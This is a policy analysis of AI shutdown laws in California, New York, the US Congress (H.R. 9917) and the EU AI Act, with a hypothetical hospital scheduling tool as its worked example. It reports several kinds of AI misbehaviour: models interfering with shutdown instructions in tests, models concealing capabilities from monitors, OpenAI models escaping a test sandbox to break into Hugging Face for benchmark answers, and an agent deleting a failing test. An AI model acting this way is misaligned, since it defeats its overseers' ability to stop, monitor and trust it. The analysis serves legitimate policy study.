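Wiener agreed to the amendment, but the signed law does not include it. The next analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill without the amendment. It lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, such as removing independent audits and "simplifying disclosure requirements", but does not name the shutdown disclosure or explain why it was removed.

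Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and its main requirements have applied since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in the AI law database AGORA, contains no duty to have a shutdown capability or to disclose one. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover in its published safety framework. The closest to shutdown is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", which a developer can address without mentioning shutdown.

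A developer can still bind itself to shut down a model, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A company that promised a shutdown after a particular kind of incident and failed to carry it out would break the law and face a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 1047's protocols would have worked similarly, but that bill required developers to have the ability to shut a model down and to describe when they would use it. Under SB 53, a developer may leave shutdown out of its framework, or remove an earlier promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

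### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not appear to contain a shutdown duty either. The California committee compared it with SB 53 in July 2025, after New York's legislature had passed it but before the governor had signed it. The comparison covers safety protocols, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protections and penalties, but not shutdown. The committee would probably have mentioned a duty to be able to switch models off, since that would have been an obvious difference and its analysis discussed shutdown elsewhere.

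The RAISE Act became law later in 2025, and New York has since amended it. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the act in a 2026 press release as building on SB 53, so it probably did not gain a shutdown duty. According to the same release, Illinois passed the first law requiring outside safety auditors in 2026, which revived a different part of SB 1047.

### What SB 53 means for the hospital

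The hypothetical developer's large model exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. If they did, the company that makes the hospital's scheduling tool can read the framework, which may not cover when the developer would stop the model or how much warning customers would get. If their revenue was lower, the developer only has to publish a shorter report when it releases the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses.

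Under the July amendment, the software company would have learned whether a sufficiently large developer could shut the model down, but not whether the hospital's timetable would stop with it. It would have learned nothing about other people's copies of the smaller open-weight model, since the developer does not control them. SB 53 requires the developer to notify the authorities if it discovers a critical safety incident involving the large model, and to do so within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer may keep the model running while it does this, unless its own framework or another law requires it to stop.

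## Giving officials the power to order a shutdown

SB 1047 would have left the decision to stop a model to its developer and, in a dispute, to a court. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), now before the US Congress, would impose a shutdown duty on developers and also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

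In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post, but he starts in January, too late for the post to help him meet that deadline.

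### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Unlike SB 1047, the bill sets no minimum number of operations. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that supply a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

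The revenue test could miss new models if DHS counted revenue model by model. A model released in February would have earned nothing in the previous year, so its developer would have no duties for it until the following January at the earliest, and developers often replace their best models within a year. DHS could probably avoid this by adding up the revenue from all of a company's large models, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days and every year after that. It could presumably change the dollar thresholds too. Congress would therefore leave much of the bill's scope to DHS, which would also enforce it.

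The hypothetical developer's $150 million model meets the cost threshold, so the developer would have duties if the model earned enough. The company that makes the hospital scheduling tool also operates a product containing the model, but it is very unlikely to earn $500 million from it. A much larger software company might earn that much, and it would then need to be able to stop another company's model inside its own products.

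### What a company would have to be able to do

DHS would have to make rules requiring each covered company to maintain four technical abilities:

- stopping inference;
- ending users' access;
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS has identified as risky or unlawful, or as breaking the terms of service;
- shutting the system down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Shutdown may also cover the surrounding software, such as the tools an agent uses to act. The bill's list omits training, which SB 1047 covered, so a company would not need a way to interrupt a training run.

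Suspending individual accounts is probably the most useful of the four, because a company can cut off one dangerous customer without shutting down the service for everyone else. But the clause only requires companies to be able to suspend accounts. If DHS identified a risky account, the company would not have to suspend it unless DHS also had grounds for an order.

When DHS writes the rules, it must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a range of responses that match how severe and immediate a risk is. Throttling is at the mild end of the range. A company slows the model's output, limits users' access or gives the model less computing power. The company could also disable one capability, such as running code, or suspend the whole system. It could switch operations that depend on the model to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. DHS must also consider whether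 such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

DHS could consider all this and still require only the four basic abilities, which don't include slowing a model down or going back to an earlier version. The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the bill as requiring developers of AI models to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". But developers would have to be able to throttle a model only if DHS's rules required it.

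### When Homeland Security could issue an order

DHS could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would act through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto the order. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
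- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave.

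Only one of the four categories requires any damage, so DHS would not have to wait for a disaster. The loss-of-control category is especially broad because it covers systems that pursue unintended goals and sets no minimum level of harm. It arguably includes an agent that deletes a failing software test when its user asked it to repair the program. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but it does not limit the category to them.

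The power is also narrow because DHS can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. If a developer's tests showed that its model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, DHS could not order the developer to stop the model on that basis. In researchers' tests, some models have interfered with instructions to shut down, but those results would not support an order either. The sponsors' press release refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which suggests a preventive power that the text does not contain. The graduated framework does apply to a "credible risk" of an incident, but it concerns what companies must be able to do, and DHS's power to give orders comes from a separate clause.

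A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That deadline is hard to reconcile with an emergency power, because a company could lawfully wait two weeks before telling DHS that its model had resisted a shutdown. DHS might hear sooner from a victim or the press, and it could subpoena documents and testimony.

### What would happen after an order

The action DHS orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may involve using any of the four required abilities, and the wording also allows milder measures. DHS would not need a judge's approval or a hearing beforehand.

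The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the system has been operating. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and the company restore the model later. The company would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order. DHS would then have to check compliance itself, for example by auditing the company or inspecting its premises, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

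A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't remove that power. For a model that thousands of businesses use every day, a quick suspension by the court would probably matter more than reconsideration by DHS.

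The bill does not specify how long an order lasts or what a company must show before it can restart its model. A developer that fixed the fault after two weeks would have missed the 48-hour window. DHS could presumably lift the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that decision.

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the act, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would quickly ruin it. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day and might find paying the fine cheaper than complying. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, and defying a judge is much riskier than paying a fine.

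### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the models had escaped from a restricted test environment and reached the open internet while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had not yet released at least one of them.

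The sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger the bill addresses. On 6 August, Lieu said that Congress should pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But Virtualization Review points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the sponsors probably did not write the trigger with the break-in in mind, and the trigger fits it badly.

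The main difficulty is the exclusion for testing. OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation" in which it had prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. If everything the models did during that evaluation counts as structured testing, there was no covered incident and DHS could not have issued an order.

DHS could reply that what the models did outside the test environment was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live systems were plainly not part of one. On this view, the models were pursuing an unintended goal outside the test, which is a loss-of-control scenario. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or require to take place in a controlled environment. A company challenging an order would have a good argument that an evaluation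 remains structured testing even when it goes wrong.

OpenAI could also have argued that the bill did not apply to an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering systems that companies offer to third parties. The definition of a covered system favours DHS because it depends only on the cost of computing power, but the duties fall on companies that make "such technology" available to others. OpenAI sells other models, and the bill does not make clear whether the company's duties for those models extend to one it is still testing.

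An order might not have achieved much anyway, because switching off the models that OpenAI's customers use would not have stopped an internal test. DW, the German broadcaster, similarly noted that kill switches would not stop a product still in testing.

This gap is serious because the break-in was not unique. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Congress could close most of the gap by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment and applying the shutdown duty to models that companies run internally. Developers could still provoke bad behaviour in a sealed test without risking a shutdown order.

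### The models that export controls took offline

The federal government had already used a different law to cut off access to AI models six weeks before the bill was introduced. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that temporarily took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Lieu wrote in an opinion piece that the government had concluded the models' safeguards were not good enough to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents.

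Export controls restrict the supply of goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They are an awkward way to stop a hosted model, which may have users in most countries and many foreign users inside the United States. A developer that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign nationals may have to cut off everyone to comply, so an export control can have the effect of a shutdown order.

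Lieu discussed the episode to answer people who argue that the government already has the powers it needs. He said officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He is right that H.R. 9917 would be better in these respects. It lists the events that justify an order, requires a proportionate response and sets deadlines for appeals.

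But his bill, H.R. 9917, would not have let DHS do what the Commerce Department did in June. The government was worried about what the models might enable, and the bill allows an order only after an incident has happened. It would add a more careful procedure for some emergencies, but officials with the same worry would again have to improvise with export controls, whose use the bill does not limit.

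### Kennedy's bill and California's plan

A Senate proposal would have given the government less power. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Like SB 1047, it would not have let officials order a shutdown, and companies would have decided when to use the switch. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study could delay action.

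Two days later, Governor Newsom of California signed an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order called for recommendations, and Newsom named four outside experts to advise on them: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Proposals then under consideration included requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

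The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, Newsroom America reports. The state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown.

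Public accounts of the plan leave the most important legal questions open. Newsroom America reports that "the state" could use the power in "an emergency". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes state officials ordering the shutdown of systems "they deem dangerous". Neither identifies which official would decide, what evidence that official would need or which court would review the decision. H.R. 9917 answers all three questions, though not always well.

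If "deem dangerous" accurately describes their power, California's officials could order a shutdown before any incident, which DHS could not. They could act on an alarming test result or on an incident that began in an evaluation. This broader power would also make a mistaken or politically motivated order harder to challenge, because a judge can more easily check whether an incident happened than whether a prediction of danger was sound. A good bill might allow preventive orders but let them expire after a few days unless a court extends them.

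The legislature would have to pass a bill for the recommendations to become law, and since Newsom leaves office in January 2027, his successor would probably decide whether to sign it. Congress could restrict what states may do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That list covers several parts of California's plan, but not shutdown orders. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal rules.

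### Who decides, and what exactly stops?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This is a fair description of California's plan so far. H.R. 9917 names the decision-maker and lists the grounds for a shutdown, so the criticism of that bill mainly concerns what would be shut off.

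The bill's definition of an AI system includes AI itself and any software, hardware or other tool that uses AI to operate autonomously. An order to shut down the hypothetical developer's "system" could therefore mean the model, which would stop every product built on it, or only the developer's own chatbot, which would leave the hospital's scheduling tool running. It is also unclear whether an order would still apply after the developer retrained the model slightly and renamed it. DHS could avoid both problems by specifying which models and products an order covers, but the bill does not require it to do so.

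Other critics fear that officials would abuse this power. WCBM's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (2026) warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, since DHS could use it only in a covered incident, would have to consult two other officials and report to Congress, and would face court review.

Still, these limits are weaker than they look. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will. An administration in a dispute with a developer could search for an incident that fits the loose definition of loss of control, and with a widely used model it would probably find one. It could then order a shutdown that took effect before a judge saw the evidence. The proportionality requirement is the best protection against this, because a court could strike down a full shutdown ordered over a trivial incident, but by then the developer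 might have lost many of its customers.

Lieu has answered such worries partly by describing himself as a progressive Democrat and his co-sponsor, Moran, as a conservative Republican. Support from both parties makes it less likely that the sponsors designed the power to use against one party's opponents, but it does not restrain whoever holds the power later. Kennedy's solution of leaving the switch with the companies removes the risk of political abuse, but it relies on the judgement of a company that may have caused the emergency and would lose money by ending it.

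### Would an order stop the model?

A widely used model runs in many data centres at once. If one data centre fails, software normally redirects users' requests to another. Officials who cut the power to one building might therefore only slow the model down. To stop it completely, they would need help from the developer or from every company whose machines it runs on.

A shutdown order binds the developer, wherever its servers are. To comply, the developer must know where every copy of its AI system runs, including copies on rented machines and in backup sites that start automatically. Rehearsing a shutdown would reveal copies the developer had forgotten. H.R. 9917 does not clearly require rehearsals, but DHS's rules could.

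DW objects that the act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. This is true of most regulation, and the audits and daily fines give companies strong reasons to cooperate. DW also reports concerns that models may one day bypass a kill switch. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for an order, but that order may be no more effective than the first instruction. Stopping the model would then depend more on the people who run the data centres than on the developer, and unlike SB 1047, H.R. 9917 has no separate shutdown duty for them. An order to the developer also would not stop copies that other people had already downloaded.

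### The harm a shutdown can do

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, arguing that AI will soon be part of so many activities that a broad requirement would affect search engines and medical tools. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A rule limited to the largest models would not require that, but shutting down one of those models could still disrupt prescription software that depends on it.

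In the running example, suppose DHS finds that the developer's large model has been attacking other companies' computers while working for a customer. The effect on the hospital depends on which measure DHS orders, which is why graduated measures matter.

| Measure | Likely effect on the hospital |
|---|---|
| Suspending the account where the attacks began | None |
| Disabling the model's ability to run code | None, unless the scheduling tool uses it |
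| Throttling the model's output | The timetable arrives late |
| Returning to an earlier version of the model | A timetable arrives, but its quality may have changed |
| Stopping inference or shutting down the model | No new timetable |

Suspending one account would be best for the hospital, but it works only if the problem is confined to that account. If the behaviour could appear in any customer's work, DHS may have good reason to stop the whole model. Returning to an earlier version could then be a useful compromise, provided that version does not have the fault and the developer has kept it ready to run.

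The bill gives hospitals little protection. DHS must consider the disruption of critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the clause on orders does not repeat this instruction. That clause requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS could order a full shutdown after a grave incident without formally weighing the effect on hospitals. A reviewing court might still expect DHS to weigh that effect.

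The hospital would also get notice late. The developer has to notify operators and users once it receives the order, but it does not know that the hospital exists, so it would notify the software company. The software company would then have to tell the hospital, perhaps after staff there had noticed that the timetable was missing. Neither of them could use the bill's appeal procedure, which is open only to the company that received the order.

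A sudden stop can also leave work half finished. If the order took effect while the scheduling tool was running, the tool might already have written part of the new timetable into the hospital's database and sent letters to some patients. Staff would then have two inconsistent timetables and would need to find out which date each patient had received. Abruptly stopping an agent that was moving files or changing a power network's settings could be more dangerous than letting it finish the current step. Developers could reduce this risk by first refusing new tasks and giving running tasks a few minutes to end safely, except when the tasks themselves are the danger.

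Customers might not be able to switch to a rival's model either, because thousands of them would be trying at the same time and the rival might not have enough computing power for them all. Some organisations also use AI to defend their networks, so an order that stopped a model during a cyberattack could disable part of the defence as well as the attacker.

These costs are a reason to prepare for shutdowns, but they do not show that officials should never order one. A hospital can manage for a few days without automated scheduling if it keeps a recent copy of the timetable and some staff who can revise it by hand. This hospital has let its clerks go, and the software company has no backup model. H.R. 9917 would not require either to have a fallback, although its list of graduated measures includes moving dependent operations to a backup system.

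## How EU authorities can withdraw or recall an AI system

The EU AI Act already lets officials take AI systems off the market, while Congress and California are still debating shutdown orders. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid of central and national supervision, with national authorities enforcing the rules on AI systems. The procedure begins with the provider, moves to an authority in one country and can end with a measure that covers the whole EU.

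An EU authority can act before an incident occurs, unlike Homeland Security under H.R. 9917. But it usually has to show that the system breaches the Act, and as of December 2026 most of the rules that a dangerous system might breach do not yet apply.

### The provider has to act first

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. It must do all this even if no official has asked it to, and it first chooses which of the four measures to take.

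A provider must take one of these measures if its system breaches the Act, but a system can be dangerous without breaching it. If the provider learns that its system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if a deployer reported the problem, and inform the authorities. A provider that sincerely believes its dangerous system complies with the Act therefore has to investigate, but Article 20 does not expressly require it to take the system offline.

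### What the authority has to find

An authority can start an evaluation when it has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk. This might be a provider's own report, a newspaper story or a complaint, which any person or company can make. The AI Act takes its definition of risk from the 2019 regulation on product checks. Roughly, a product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable, given its purpose and the ways people can be expected to use it. The Act counts only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

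The hospital's scheduling tool presents a risk in this sense if it keeps postponing urgent operations, but not if it only wastes money by sometimes leaving an operating theatre empty for an hour. If it regularly put disabled patients last, it might also threaten fundamental rights, and the authority would then have to work with the national body that protects those rights.

The authority evaluates the system against all of the AI Act's requirements, so it may find a breach unrelated to its original suspicion. Article 74 gives it full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess the system and has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. If the system relies on another company's model, its provider may know little about that model. The authority can ask the Commission's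 AI Office to obtain the missing information from the model's developer.

The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, which could easily take longer than every later step in the national procedure.

### The order and its deadline

If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's text of Article 79. The authority can set a much shorter deadline than the maximum of 15 working days. The article does not rank the three options, but the 2019 regulation requires measures to be proportionate, so an authority could hardly require a recall if a software update would remove the danger just as quickly.

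The same regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before the authority decides. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. An EU authority can therefore move about as fast as Homeland Security could under H.R. 9917, if it already has evidence of a breach.

The order can go to any "operator", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. An authority could, for example, order a hospital to stop using an AI tool. If the provider receives the order, it must correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU, even though the authority is responsible for only one country.

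If the company does not do enough in time, the authority must take provisional measures itself. It can restrict or ban the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it.

### From one country to the whole EU

The authority has to notify the Commission and the other member states of its provisional measures without undue delay. The notice identifies the system, explains the risk and includes the company's arguments. Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 79 lists four grounds that the authority must indicate if they apply:

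- a practice that the Act prohibits outright;
- a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems;
- shortcomings in the technical standards that the provider followed;
- a breach of the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

If nobody objects within three months, the Act treats the measure as justified, and the authorities in the other countries must also take appropriate measures without undue delay. In this way, one country can get a system removed from the entire EU market.

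An objection from a single country sends the case to the Commission. *Article 81* also lets the Commission open a review itself if it considers the measure contrary to EU law. The Commission consults the company and the country that took the measure, then decides within six months of the original notice, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves it only three months. If it upholds the measure, all member states must restrict the system; otherwise, the first country must lift the measure. Neither article suspends the national measure in the meantime, so the company presumably stays off that country's market unless a court intervenes.

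Prohibited practices have shorter deadlines, with 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

### Misclassified systems, compliant systems and missing paperwork

Three other articles adapt this procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* covers providers that wrongly decide their system is not high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, but the Act lets a provider conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. The authority sets the deadline, and the 15-day limit does not apply. A provider that misses the deadline faces fines and the same national and EU-wide measures as under Article 79. A provider that deliberately misclassified its system faces a fine even if it then complies.

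A system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* covers such cases, but only for high-risk systems. The authority must require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, whether it is to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The text doesn't mention withdrawal or recall, but either could be an appropriate measure if nothing milder would work. The country must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the national measure is justified. The Commission has no deadline, and the measure isn't automatically considered justified if other countries don't object, so an EU-wide response could take longer than it would for a system that broke the rules.

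Under Article 83 of the EU AI Act, an authority can recall a high-risk system for uncorrected formal faults, even if the system has never endangered anyone. These faults include a missing CE mark, an incorrect declaration of conformity and a failure to register in the EU database. The authority first sets a period for the provider to correct the fault. If the fault remains, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or ensure that it is withdrawn or recalled. The measure must be proportionate, and a recall over a badly drafted declaration probably would not be.

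### Systems outside the national procedure

Medical devices and some other products have their own EU laws. Where those laws already contain an equivalent procedure, national authorities apply it to the AI system instead of Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act.

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, also moved supervision of many AI systems to the AI Office. The amendment's text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the office also supervises systems that belong to very large search engines and online platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

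The AI Office would therefore be responsible for the hypothetical developer's own chatbot. The hospital's scheduling tool would stay with the national authority, because the software company built it on someone else's model. If a national authority suspected that the chatbot didn't comply with the rules, it could only ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act.

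The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority. Before withdrawing or recalling a system, it must notify the authority of each country affected. It must also show the company its preliminary findings before formally deciding that the company has broken the rules. It can make a company's promises legally binding. To enforce its decisions, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. Because these penalties are tied to income or turnover, a company would find them harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the fixed daily fines in H.R. 9917.

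### The stop button

Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The people the deployer assigns to this task must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

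The Act does not define a safe state. For the scheduling tool, it would probably mean finishing or undoing the timetable that the tool is writing.

A recall aims to take an AI tool away from every deployer in a country, and the law requires evidence and reasons for it. Under Article 14, a deployer's staff can stop the system without having to prove anything, and can restart it later. If one hospital stops the tool, other hospitals can keep using it, and the underlying model keeps serving its other customers. SB 1047 would have required the model's developer to be able to stop the model itself.

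Article 79 does not repeat the requirement that a system halt safely, so a provider could comply with a recall by cutting off the system while it is running.

### The hospital's scheduling tool in 2028

The tool as described is probably not high-risk, because it takes the staff rota as given and makes a timetable, and Annex III does not mention hospital scheduling. The Digital Omnibus adds that software used solely for efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That could matter if the company built the tool into a regulated medical device.

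Annex III does list systems that allocate work according to people's individual behaviour or personal traits. Suppose that in January 2028 the software company adds a feature that chooses the nurses for each operation, partly by how quickly they have worked before, which makes the tool high-risk. The feature keeps choosing the same fast nurses, and some of them work 16 hours without a proper break. The company never considered fatigue when it assessed the tool's risks, although the Act required it to.

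The table follows a case in which the company disputes the problem, there are no public holidays and the authority does not treat the matter as urgent.

| Date | What happens | The hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2028 | The hospital notices the long shifts, stops the tool and tells the company | Managers write the timetable by hand |
| 8 August | The company starts investigating and informs the authority. It releases an update but denies any breach | It restarts the tool |
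| 14 August | The authority begins its evaluation | It continues to use the tool |
| 4 September | The authority finds a breach and gives the company ten working days to comment | No change |
| 19 September | The authority orders the company to correct the tool or recall it within 15 working days | No change |
| 10 October | The deadline passes, and the tool still overworks some nurses | No change |
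| 11 October | The authority recalls the tool nationally and notifies the Commission and the other countries | It loses the tool |
| 11 January 2029 | If nobody has objected, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act | It still has no tool |
| 11 April 2029 | If a country has objected, the Commission must decide by this date | It gets the tool back only if the Commission rejects the measure or the company fixes the fault |

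The national recall comes about two months after the first suspicion. An EU-wide measure takes five months if nobody objects and up to eight if somebody does. The authority could shorten the national stage to days by hearing the company afterwards and setting a very short deadline, but it cannot shorten the three-month period for objections.

The later dates matter only if the company resists. A cooperative company would correct the tool in August for all its customers in Europe, which would end the case. The procedure takes longest with the providers that most need an order, though a company that ignores an order also risks fines.

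### Recalling a hosted tool and an installed one

If the company hosts the scheduling tool on its own servers, it can comply with the October recall by closing the accounts of every hospital in that country. The authority can check this by asking a hospital to try logging in. Because the recall is national, hospitals in the other 26 countries might keep using the faulty tool until January or later. The company would be in breach by then, because the September order obliged it to correct the tool across the EU. To stop hospitals in those countries from using the tool sooner, their own authorities would have to act.

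Recalling an installed tool takes more work. Suppose the company also sells a version that runs entirely on a hospital's own machines, with its own copy of a model. Unless the company can cancel the software's licence remotely, it has to rely on each hospital to stop using the tool. A hospital that has dismissed its scheduling clerks may be tempted to ignore the request.

The authority can obtain the customer list and use its power over deployers to order each hospital to stop using the tool, which the provider cannot do. It would still have to check the hospitals one by one. Copies may also survive in backups, and a hospital that restored its systems after a server failure could unintentionally bring the recalled tool back.

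In both cases the developer's model keeps running. If the fault lay in the model, other scheduling tools built on it might make the same mistake, and authorities using Article 79 would have to deal with each tool separately.

### What authorities can enforce in late 2026

In EU law, a rule can be in force before it is "applicable". Regulators can enforce it only once it is applicable, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The table gives the main dates for withdrawal and recall after the Digital Omnibus, based on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and Future of Life Institute's text of the amendment.

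| Applicable from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 79 to 83 and the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III |
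| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products that other EU laws regulate |

Authorities can already order a withdrawal or recall, but they have few grounds for doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute's page on Article 20, the provider's own duty under that article starts with the high-risk requirements, in 2027 or 2028, and so does the duty to include a stop button. Articles 80, 82 and 83 concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems start on the same dates, so these three articles probably don't apply to anything yet.

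An authority could now use Article 79 against an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people, since such apps have been prohibited since 2 December. Using it against a hospital scheduling tool that overworked nurses would be much harder. The authority might instead try the 2019 regulation, which Article 74 extends to AI systems. It requires authorities to withdraw or recall products that present a serious risk if nothing else would remove the risk, and that provision does not mention a breach. The company could argue that the AI Act's own procedures are more specific and take priority, and the EU's courts would have to decide.

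A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the company had never added its feature for choosing nurses, a later change to Annex III might therefore not have affected a private clinic's copy of the tool. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning them, even where a redesign would make them safer.

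No authority appears to have publicly ordered a withdrawal or recall under the Act by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that governments' representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates the national authorities, exchanged experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices on 18 November, but it mentions no such order. Companies may have quietly withdrawn systems voluntarily.

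### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, but most missed the deadline, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026). By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The European Commission's list that spring also had eight entries, three of which still awaited a final national decision. France, Germany and Poland were among the countries without an entry.

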